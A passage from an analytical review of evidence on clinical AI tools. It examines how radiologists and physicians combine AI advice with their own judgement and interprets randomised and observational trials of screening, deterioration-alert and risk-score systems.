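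The harm arises because radiologists also treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the risk of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a score that is four times as common in patients with the abnormality as in those without it. If the score were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 1 to 1, a risk of 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to about 30%. But if the score reflects only the same shadow, it adds no information and the risk is still 20%, so the radiologist has moved too far even while giving the score less weight than independent evidence warrants.

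Radiologists can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them. For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives a probability of 30%. A radiologist who has already seen something suspicious might expect a real abnormality to score much higher. A score of 30% should then lower the radiologist's estimate, even though it is above the 10% rate among all patients.

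These results are consistent with the evidence of automation bias from experiments with planted errors. A clinician can give a tool too little weight overall and still be misled when it is wrong, because giving even a little weight to a wrong prediction moves the clinician's answer toward it.

The weight clinicians give to AI may also change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a hospital system where radiologists at first rejected 30% of the lung clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had studied 50 example cases with AI output before they started, and about 60% had used AI tools before, but they did not have years of experience with the tool being tested.

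Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. In most cases the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its output. A radiologist with AI would be the best choice far more often if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The researchers did not consider whether the law allows a tool to act without a clinician. They defined accuracy as agreement with the five specialists because many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, but the main results held under several other definitions.

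In Vaccaro's 2026 analysis, pairs did better by both comparisons when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Experiments that divide the work this way may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

### Differences between radiologists

With the AI, 48% of Agarwal's radiologists improved and others got worse. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment to try to predict who would benefit. They measured error as the difference in percentage points between a radiologist's probability estimate and the specialists'. The AI's effect ranged from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points. Radiologists' errors without AI varied more than the AI's effect did, but the effect was still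 large enough to change some radiologists' rankings.

Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists benefited from AI. Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it either, which contradicts the common assumption that weaker readers need the tool most.

The assumption that weaker readers benefit more from AI may come partly from regression to the mean. Suppose a radiologist has bad luck on ten X-rays read without AI, then reads the same ten with AI and has average luck. The radiologist will look weak and the AI helpful, even if the AI had no effect. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, each extra point of error without AI was associated with an apparent benefit of 0.36 points. When they used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the relationship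 was no longer statistically significant. The same error can occur in any study that measures weak readers' improvement on the cases used to identify them as weak.

The accuracy of the AI mattered more. Radiologists benefited less when its predictions were further from the specialists' opinion, both overall and for half of the individual conditions. Agarwal and colleagues also cite later work by Martin (2026), in which people who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. That makes sense if the important skill is knowing when to defer, but a hospital would find it hard to select staff on this basis without testing them first.

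### Physicians with a language model

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that physicians with access to a language model did not diagnose written cases significantly better than those with their usual resources. The median score with usual resources was 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Unlike chest X-ray software, which gives a few probabilities, a language model can explain a diagnosis and answer questions about it, which might be expected to help doctors judge when it is right. The researchers suggested that the physicians lacked the skill and experience to prompt the model well.

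Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for physicians and AI to work together. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and could revise them after seeing the AI's analysis. Graders scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

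| | Whose answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | First answers of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group | 75% |
| AI second | Final answers of the same 43 physicians | 82% |
| AI first | Answers of the other 27 physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 of the model's own answers | 87% |

Physicians in both groups improved with AI, but neither group outperformed the model. The differences between each group and the model were not statistically significant, but 30 model answers are too few to show that physicians matched it.

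The trial had no separate group that worked without AI. The 7-point gain in the AI-second group is the difference between the same physicians' first and final answers, so part of it may come from taking a second look at the case.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, which used the same cases and scoring. This is plausible, but the physicians also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to the custom system or an ordinary chatbot.

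The AI also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A score could fall because the physician gave up a good answer for a bad suggestion, or stay the same because the physician was already right or ignored a good suggestion. Everett and colleagues did not separately report how physicians responded to right and wrong suggestions, so the trial does not show whether the design reduced over-reliance, or whether it did so without increasing under-reliance.

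Both trials tested models that are now old. Everett and colleagues finished enrolling physicians in January 2025, and doctors may add less to newer models. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 written cases right, and the doctor could correct three of its five errors. Even if the doctor corrects all three, the pair will beat the model only if the doctor rejects no more than two of its correct answers.

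A high score for a model tested alone does not show how well it would perform in a clinic, or how well a doctor would perform with it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues claim "superhuman performance" in the title of a preprint about one language model and physicians' reasoning tasks, but written cases already contain the history, examination findings and test results that a doctor normally has to collect. Everett and colleagues add that written cases may suit language models unusually well, because the models' training data often includes similar cases. The model in their trial still misread some details. For example, it described a temperature of 99.6°F as a fever, and corrected itself only when a physician objected.

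### Committing to a judgement first

Many researchers recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should limit anchoring, in which an early suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. The physicians in Everett's AI-second group did this but scored no better than those who saw the AI first. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) and 9 points higher on final diagnosis and next steps. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

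The order of presentation also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the AI-second cases but only 3% of the AI-first cases. The researchers think the physician's answers influenced the model, even though it had been told to disregard them. If so, the AI's agreement did little to confirm the physician's diagnoses, and a physician who took it for an independent opinion would make the same mistake as Agarwal's radiologists. A better system would have the AI finish its analysis without seeing the physician's answers, and show that analysis only after the physician had committed to those answers.

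The AI-second group may therefore have done worse because physicians stuck with their first answers, or because they received worse advice. The trial cannot separate these explanations. The result also depends on the model being accurate. If seeing the AI's advice first makes physicians follow it more, it would lower their scores if the model were often wrong.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only one that compared showing clinicians the AI's recommendation before and after they made their own judgement. Clinicians in that study also did better when they saw the recommendation first. Both experiments found some advantage in that order, and neither shows that having clinicians commit to a judgement first reduces over-reliance on the AI without raising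 under-reliance.

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's is useful in research, because recording their answers both before and after shows how they relied on the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting their options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from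 three other language models.

Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over three cases with right advice and three with wrong advice. This suggests that the nudges did more good than harm when half the advice was wrong, but it does not show that they reduced over-reliance without raising under-reliance. The average would be about the same whether physicians gained 15 points on the cases with wrong advice and nothing on the others, or gained 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and lost 5 on the others.

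Whether the nudge helps or harms depends on how often the model is wrong. In the second scenario, if a hospital's model were wrong in 10% of cases, the nudge would produce a gain of 20 points in those cases and a loss of 5 points in the other 90%. The average would fall by 2.5 points because physicians would reject too much good advice.

Besides encouraging caution, the traffic light gave physicians new evidence about the case, namely the verdict of three other models. This could be useful in practice, provided the other models detect the errors. They may detect inserted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself, because different models can share the same weaknesses. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about using one AI system to check another.

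### Design features with consistent support

Jackson and colleagues reviewed only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Their two most consistent findings were that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI influenced how readily they accepted its advice (10 of 11 studies) and that wrong advice lowered their performance (9 of 10). Neither prior attitudes nor the accuracy of the advice is a feature of the interface. None of the studies tested whether attitudes affected clinicians' accuracy, so a campaign to increase their trust might only make them accept more advice, both right and wrong.

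Researchers have studied explanations more than any other design feature, and the results are mixed. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice in two studies, but in three they did more harm when the AI was wrong. Explanations of the individual decision seemed to work better than general descriptions of the model, though few studies compared them.

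Results were more favourable in Vaccaro's 2026 analysis, where people improved more when the AI gave explanations. But this finding covers generative AI in all fields and comes from comparing different experiments, so it is weaker evidence about clinical tools than a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to see explanations or not.

There is little evidence on whether showing clinicians the AI's certainty helps or harms their decisions. Jackson and colleagues found two studies. In one, clinicians diagnosed better overall when they could see the AI's certainty, but did worse when the displayed certainty was high. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

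The wording of advice can also change clinicians' behaviour without improving it. In one study, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its output recommended an action than when it only described the findings. A hospital should therefore be confident in the tool's accuracy before choosing the firmer wording.

Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how well the clinician and the AI perform separately and together, how much clinicians trust the AI, and how often they accept its advice. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings. None of the studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the tool, which could help them learn when to defer to it.

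## Randomised trials in patient care

Nearly all of the experiments so far ended when a clinician gave an answer, whereas a randomised trial in patient care measures what happens to patients afterwards. Researchers randomly choose which patients, wards or clinics get a tool, so that the groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare outcomes such as deaths, hospital admissions or missed cancers.

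### The tool and the response

A risk score can improve a patient's health only if someone acts on it and the action works. Suppose 100 hospital patients would deteriorate without intervention. A tool flags 60 of them in time, staff act on half of those alerts, and acting prevents deterioration in one in five of those patients. The tool then prevents 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6 cases. Raising its sensitivity from 60% to 80% would prevent two more, while getting staff to act on every alert would prevent six more.

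A randomised trial measures patient outcomes, which depend on both the tool and how the hospital responds to it. An accuracy test measures only how well the tool identifies patients. The same software could save lives in a hospital with a team ready to respond and have no effect in a hospital without one. If a trial finds no benefit, researchers need records of what clinicians did to tell whether the tool missed patients, staff ignored the alerts or the treatment didn't help.

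Researchers can also randomise only the response to a score. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers invited women whose mammograms had been judged normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part either to have an MRI scan or not. Women in both groups had high scores, so comparing the groups can show whether MRI helps such women. To learn whether the score identifies the right women, researchers would have to compare it with another way of choosing them, such as by breast density.

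### Randomising wards instead of patients

Drug trials can randomise individual patients, but trials of risk scores and diagnostic AI often randomise whole wards or general practices, known as clusters. This is because the same nurse looks after patients in neighbouring beds. If only half of those patients had alerts, the nurse might become more watchful with everyone, or might assume that patients without alerts were well. Either way, the comparison group would no longer show what care is like without the tool.

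This makes a trial less informative for its size, because patients on the same ward share staff and tend to have similar illnesses. The usual correction is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean trial planned with 350 patients per cluster and a ρ of 0.01. These values give a design effect of about 4.5. In a simple comparison of wards with and without a tool, the 350 patients in a cluster would provide about as much information as 78 unrelated patients.

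In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Managers like this design because every cluster eventually gets the tool. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* adds that it avoids demoralising staff who would otherwise spend the whole trial in the comparison group.

The drawback is that most of the data collected while the tool is in use comes from later months. For example, three wards might switch on an alert that prevents a fifth of deaths while a pandemic steadily raises mortality.

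| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2.0% | **2.4%** | **3.2%** | **4.0%** |
| Ward B | 2.0% | 3.0% | **3.2%** | **4.0%** |
| Ward C | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | **4.0%** |

Bold figures are death rates with the alert on. They average 3.5%, compared with 2.7% with it off, so a simple comparison makes a useful alert look harmful. The benefit appears only when wards are compared within the same period. In period 2, the death rate is 2.4% in ward A, where the alert is on, and 3.0% in the other wards. Researchers use a statistical model to make such comparisons and to allow for lasting differences between wards. The model usually assumes that time affects every ward alike. If ward C had taken most of the pandemic patients in period 3, the estimated effect of the alert would include a difference in death rates that those patients caused.

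### AI in Swedish breast screening

Trials of AI in breast screening can randomise individual women instead of clusters, because a computer can show the AI's output for one mammogram and hide it for the next. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. The control group had standard double reading by two radiologists. In the other group, the software's risk score determined how the mammograms were read (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

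| AI score | Approximate share of mammograms | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One radiologist |
| 8–9 | 20% | One radiologist, with AI marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two radiologists, with AI marks |

Radiologists could see the AI score from the start but were told not to switch on the AI's marks until the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women whose mammograms scored in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked with and without AI.

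| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed.

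The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew after the mammogram. The researchers decided in advance to count AI as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, and its confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 excluded a 20% increase, so AI met the criterion.

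The trial showed that a service using AI support can nearly halve its mammogram readings without a large increase in interval cancers. It did not establish that AI support reduces them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the estimate is two fewer per 10,000 women, and the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* runs from about seven fewer to three more.

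Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Together, these made 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have made the true numbers about equal. Some of the difference is probably due to slow-growing cancers in the control group that nobody has found yet. Some of the extra 65 may also be cancers that would never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

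Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, and most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The next screening round would be a better test, because radiologists should find fewer dangerous cancers in the AI group if AI found them earlier.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). The same doubt applies to these figures, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

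MASAI also cannot show which part of the arrangement produced the extra detections. The score indicated where radiologists should concentrate, the marks highlighted suspicious areas, and the recall instruction may have changed some decisions on the highest-scoring mammograms. These influences may partly explain why detection rose by much more than the 1.33% in the simulation of AI sorting on stored mammograms, although the software and reading rules also differed.

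Most of the 16 MASAI radiologists were experienced, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. The trial used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*. A programme with less experienced readers could benefit more from the AI's marks or have more trouble with single reading.

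Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. In the first, reading work also fell by 34%. Both increases in detection are smaller than the 29% in MASAI but within its confidence interval.

### Alerts in hospital

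*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. The software used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of death. In the intervention group, physicians received an AI report, plus a warning message if the patient's risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

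If that estimate is right, the alerts prevented about one death for every 140 patients. The upper end of the interval is close to no effect, but the pattern of results supports a real benefit. Only high-risk ECGs triggered warnings, and most of the reduction in deaths was among patients with these ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

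The warning therefore probably led the physician to reassess the patient, who then got closer monitoring or treatment. The trial randomised only the alert, so it does not show which treatment saved lives, and the researchers say the mechanism is not fully clear. Cardiac deaths in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a hazard ratio of 0.07. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.56, which suggests that the estimate is based on few deaths, and the true reduction is probably smaller than 93%.

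The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler sepsis alert, with no machine learning. The software raised an alert when a patient met at least two of three criteria within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial began with 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and used a stepped-wedge design between 2019 and 2021. During control periods, the software ran without alerting staff. Once a ward switched to active alerts, each one went to the patient's nurse and physician, who had been trained by the hospital to respond and were expected to acknowledge the alert and document their assessment, according to NEJM Clinician.

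Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

As in the example of the three wards, the gap between the crude and adjusted results could be due to the model correcting for differences between the groups. The trial ran through the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert periods had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the control periods. The alert group also had more patients with weakened immune systems. The whole estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the model accounted for a period when patients and wards were changing quickly. Some wards became intensive care units for a time, and the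 researchers had to exclude their data.

Nurses and physicians each acknowledged alerts for over 70% of the flagged patients, but acknowledging an alert did not usually lead to more tests or treatment.

| Patients who met the alert criteria | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 4,299 | 5,394 |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
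| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

The adjusted result implies that the alerts prevented about 143 deaths in the alert group, or one for every 206 patients. The table implies that about 330 more flagged patients received early fluids and 370 more received antibiotics than would have at the control group's rates. These extra treatments would have had to be remarkably effective to prevent 143 deaths. The alerts may also have led staff to check patients sooner or give the same drugs earlier, which these figures don't measure. Even so, a benefit smaller than 15% seems more likely.

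The alert periods also had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and more cases of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. The adjusted odds of that infection were 30% higher (3% to 65%). Sicker patients may again explain part of this increase, but more antibiotic use would be expected to cause some of these infections, so a hospital that copies SCREEN should track them.

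### Scores on display

The score in the CONCERN trial was based on nurses' behaviour. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often, write more comments, and give or withhold certain medicines. In *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) combined such behaviours from the previous 12 hours into one score. A column in the ward's patient list showed the score as green, yellow or red. They set the colours so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. Clicking on the colour opened the reasons for the score and its trend over 72 hours.

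The researchers planned to randomise 86 wards and intensive care units in two US health systems. They randomised units because clinicians move around the hospital and would otherwise work with both groups. In control units, the score was calculated but not shown to clinicians. The main outcomes were in-hospital deaths and length of stay. Kim and colleagues report that the trial found a significant reduction in mortality, but caution that the trial took place largely in the hospitals where the tool was developed.

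CONCERN's reliance on clinicians' own suspicions, a weakness in sepsis alerts, may have been its strength, because it alerted doctors who had not been at the bedside to the nurse's worry. Rossetti and colleagues describe doctors who cover several units and have little time to read nurses' notes. But the method depends on local documentation habits. If nurses at another hospital record vital signs on a fixed schedule however worried they are, the score will have less information to use.

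Another trial of a display found no benefit. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that showed how each patient's risk was changing, based partly on continuous heart and breathing monitoring. The trial covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward, where some groups of beds had the display and others did not. The ward ran a substantial education programme, but staff did not have to respond to the display in any particular way.

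The main outcome, the number of hours free of serious events over 21 days, was the same in both groups. Serious events were death, cardiac arrest, and emergency intubation, surgery or transfer to intensive care. Among patients who had an event, those in the display group had somewhat more event-free hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients whose score rose sharply had longer stays, averaging 6.8 days compared with 3.4, so the display seems to have carried information that did not lead to better care.

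Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that staff transferred 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and tended to move sicker patients towards it. This is the clearest evidence of what clinicians did. The researchers stopped counting these patients once they moved. If sick patients left the control beds before they deteriorated, the control group would look healthier than it was, which could hide a benefit. Staff evidently valued the display, but the transfers don't show that it helped patients.

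Using beds on one ward also meant that the same staff probably looked after patients with and without the display, so what they learned from one group could affect how they cared for the other. Randomising wards is meant to prevent this.

### Risk scores in Welsh general practice

The PRISMATIC trial tested whether general practitioners (GPs) can keep patients out of hospital if they know each patient's risk. The PRISM software used 37 variables, including past hospital care, diagnoses and medicines, to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next year. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports this stepped-wedge trial, in which 32 practices with 230,099 patients switched to PRISM. Staff got two hours of training and could ask two local GPs for advice. The researchers suggested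 measures such as home visits and team reviews for high-risk patients, but left the decision to each practice.

The practices barely used the PRISM software. In the 32 practices, 58 staff registered and logged in a total of 260 times, about eight times per practice. Most practices printed lists of patients, mainly to meet the terms of a government scheme that paid them to review people at high risk. They did not have to start those reviews until they had PRISM, so the trial tested the combined effect of introducing the software and starting the required reviews.

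Emergency admissions rose by 1% in the main analysis, with a change of 0.011 in the log-transformed rate (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.013). Time in hospital rose by 3%, outpatient visits by 5%, and NHS costs by £76 per patient per year (£46 to £106). There was no evidence of a difference in deaths. Patients who answered a questionnaire reported better physical health with PRISM but slightly lower satisfaction.

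Snooks and colleagues suggest that reviewing patients revealed unmet needs and made GPs more willing to send them to hospital. This is plausible, because a GP who visits a frail patient with a high score may find an untreated infection. Admitting that patient would be good care, even though it would count as a failure in the trial.

But the results for separate risk groups make it doubtful that PRISM caused the increase. Costs rose by £61 per patient among the 80% of people with the lowest scores, whom practices had little reason to review. This group is so large that it accounts for well over half of the extra cost. If PRISM had caused the increase, it should have been concentrated in the patients whom practices reviewed, as the fall in deaths in the ECG trial was concentrated in flagged patients. A general rise in the use of health services that the statistical model did not fully remove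 is at least as likely an explanation. The confidence intervals are narrow because the trial included many patients, and they do not allow for such a trend.

Among the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, the average fell from 3.48 emergency admissions a year to 3.30, but the log-transformed analysis shows an increase. Taking logarithms gives more weight to a patient's first admission than to later ones. On the scale the researchers used, going from no admissions to one adds 0.69, while going from five to four subtracts only 0.18. Both results could be true if more patients had an admission while those with the most admissions had fewer.

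The evidence that PRISM did not reduce admissions is much stronger than the evidence that it increased them. PRISM's AUROC of 0.749 was comparable to that of similar tools, so unusually poor accuracy does not explain its failure to reduce admissions. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams, but this did not happen. GPs therefore received a list of people at risk but had little new to offer them.

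### Faster diagnosis with certified software

*AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, September 2026) reported that certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate. The primary paper is a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. RheumNow reports that the cases were written scenarios, so the trial is closer to the experiments on physicians and language models than to trials in patient care.

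All the physicians first answered without help. Half could then use Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis before using the resources | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
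| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The adjusted odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 0.99 (p = 0.979). ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3% of cases. This partly explains the result, because physicians who relied on it completely would have done no better than those who looked things up.

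Saving nearly two minutes per case would be useful if accuracy were the same, but the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that it was. MASAI addressed this by setting a limit in advance on how much worse the AI group could be and recruiting enough women to test it. Kremer and colleagues also found over-reliance and overconfidence among the physicians, which is a reason to check the time saving in real consultations, where a doctor who stops searching early might miss something.

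### Comparing the trials

| Trial | What happened to the output | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The score set the number of readers | Interval cancers no worse |
| AI-ECG | Physicians received a report and warnings | Fewer deaths |
| SCREEN | Nurses and physicians had to acknowledge alerts | Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment |
| CONCERN | Staff saw a colour in the patient list | Fewer deaths |
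| Keim-Malpass | Staff saw a risk trend on a screen | No change |
| PRISMATIC | Practices printed lists for paid reviews | Emergency admissions no lower |

Whether a model helped patients did not depend on how sophisticated it was. SCREEN's three-part rule may have saved lives, while the continuous monitoring in the Keim-Malpass trial did not. Simple rules do not always help either. Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the evidence, that found conventional warning scores with rapid response teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths.

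CONCERN found a benefit with a passive display, so the trials don't show that only alerts work. The two display trials differed in several ways. CONCERN's display passed on nurses' concerns to doctors who might not have known about them, whereas staff on a heart ward already watch their patients' monitors closely. CONCERN also kept its groups in separate units, which gave it a better chance of detecting any benefit.

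A more convincing explanation is that the trials differed in whether clinicians had an effective action available. In MASAI, a suspicious mammogram led to a recall and further tests, which every screening programme already provides. Physicians in the ECG trial could move a patient to intensive care. In PRISMATIC, GPs had to devise their own ways to prevent admissions that might be up to a year away, without the community teams that might have helped. This explanation fits the results, but it was formed after they were known, and many such explanations could fit six trials.

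The choice of outcome matters too. More intensive care was probably part of how the ECG alert saved lives, but the Keim-Malpass trial counted both death and emergency transfer to intensive care as bad events. If the display had prompted a nurse to call for help sooner and the patient had then gone to intensive care, that would have counted against the display. Mortality is therefore a safer outcome to measure, but deaths are rare enough that a trial needs many more patients.

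Researchers could separate the effect of a tool from that of the response by giving every ward the same response team and randomising only what triggers it. The South Korean trial by Kim and colleagues comes close to this. Four hospitals switched in random order from conventional warning scores to DeepCARS, a deep-learning score that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. The rapid response teams worked as before, and each hospital set the DeepCARS threshold to produce about as many alerts as the old system. A difference in cardiac arrests would therefore come mainly from which patients the score flags.

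Recruitment ended in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect the main results in 2027. Some of them work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. They planned the trial to detect a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests among patients who trigger an alert. That is far larger than the 17% and 15% reductions in deaths in the ECG and SCREEN trials, so this trial could easily miss a worthwhile benefit.

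## Non-randomised studies of patient outcomes

Most hospitals introduce a risk score without randomising anyone. To find out whether it helped, researchers compare the patients it covered with patients treated earlier, patients in hospitals still waiting for it, or patients whose scores were just below the alert threshold. These studies use records that hospitals already keep, so they can be far larger than trials, but the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

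### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest design compares outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a tool. Its main weakness is that the effects of other changes over the same period can be mistaken for effects of the tool. Timing can also mislead, because managers often introduce a tool when mortality is high, and a rate that is high partly by chance tends to fall anyway.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, reports results from using the Epic Deterioration Index with 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals. The index recalculates each patient's risk of serious decline every 15 minutes. When a score passed 60, the software notified the rapid response team, critical care staff who assess patients outside intensive care. In-hospital deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, and the risk-adjusted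 odds of death were 18% lower.

The raw figures give a 24% reduction in the odds of death, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the difference. This suggests that the later patients were less ill to begin with. The adjusted 18% reduction in odds is smaller than the 18% reduction in deaths that Pennic (2026) describes in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. Cutting the odds by 18% would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 19.8%, preventing one death for every 30 high-risk patients.

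The response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. About 12 more stays per 100 therefore had a visit, and more than one in four of these extra visits would have had to save a life to explain the 3.3 fewer deaths per 100. The teams may also have reached other patients sooner, but the visits are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths.

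The health system credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. It was also making changes unrelated to the index. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes a sepsis alert with a standard set of treatment orders, reviews of patient deaths, and efforts to ensure enough intensive care staff and beds.

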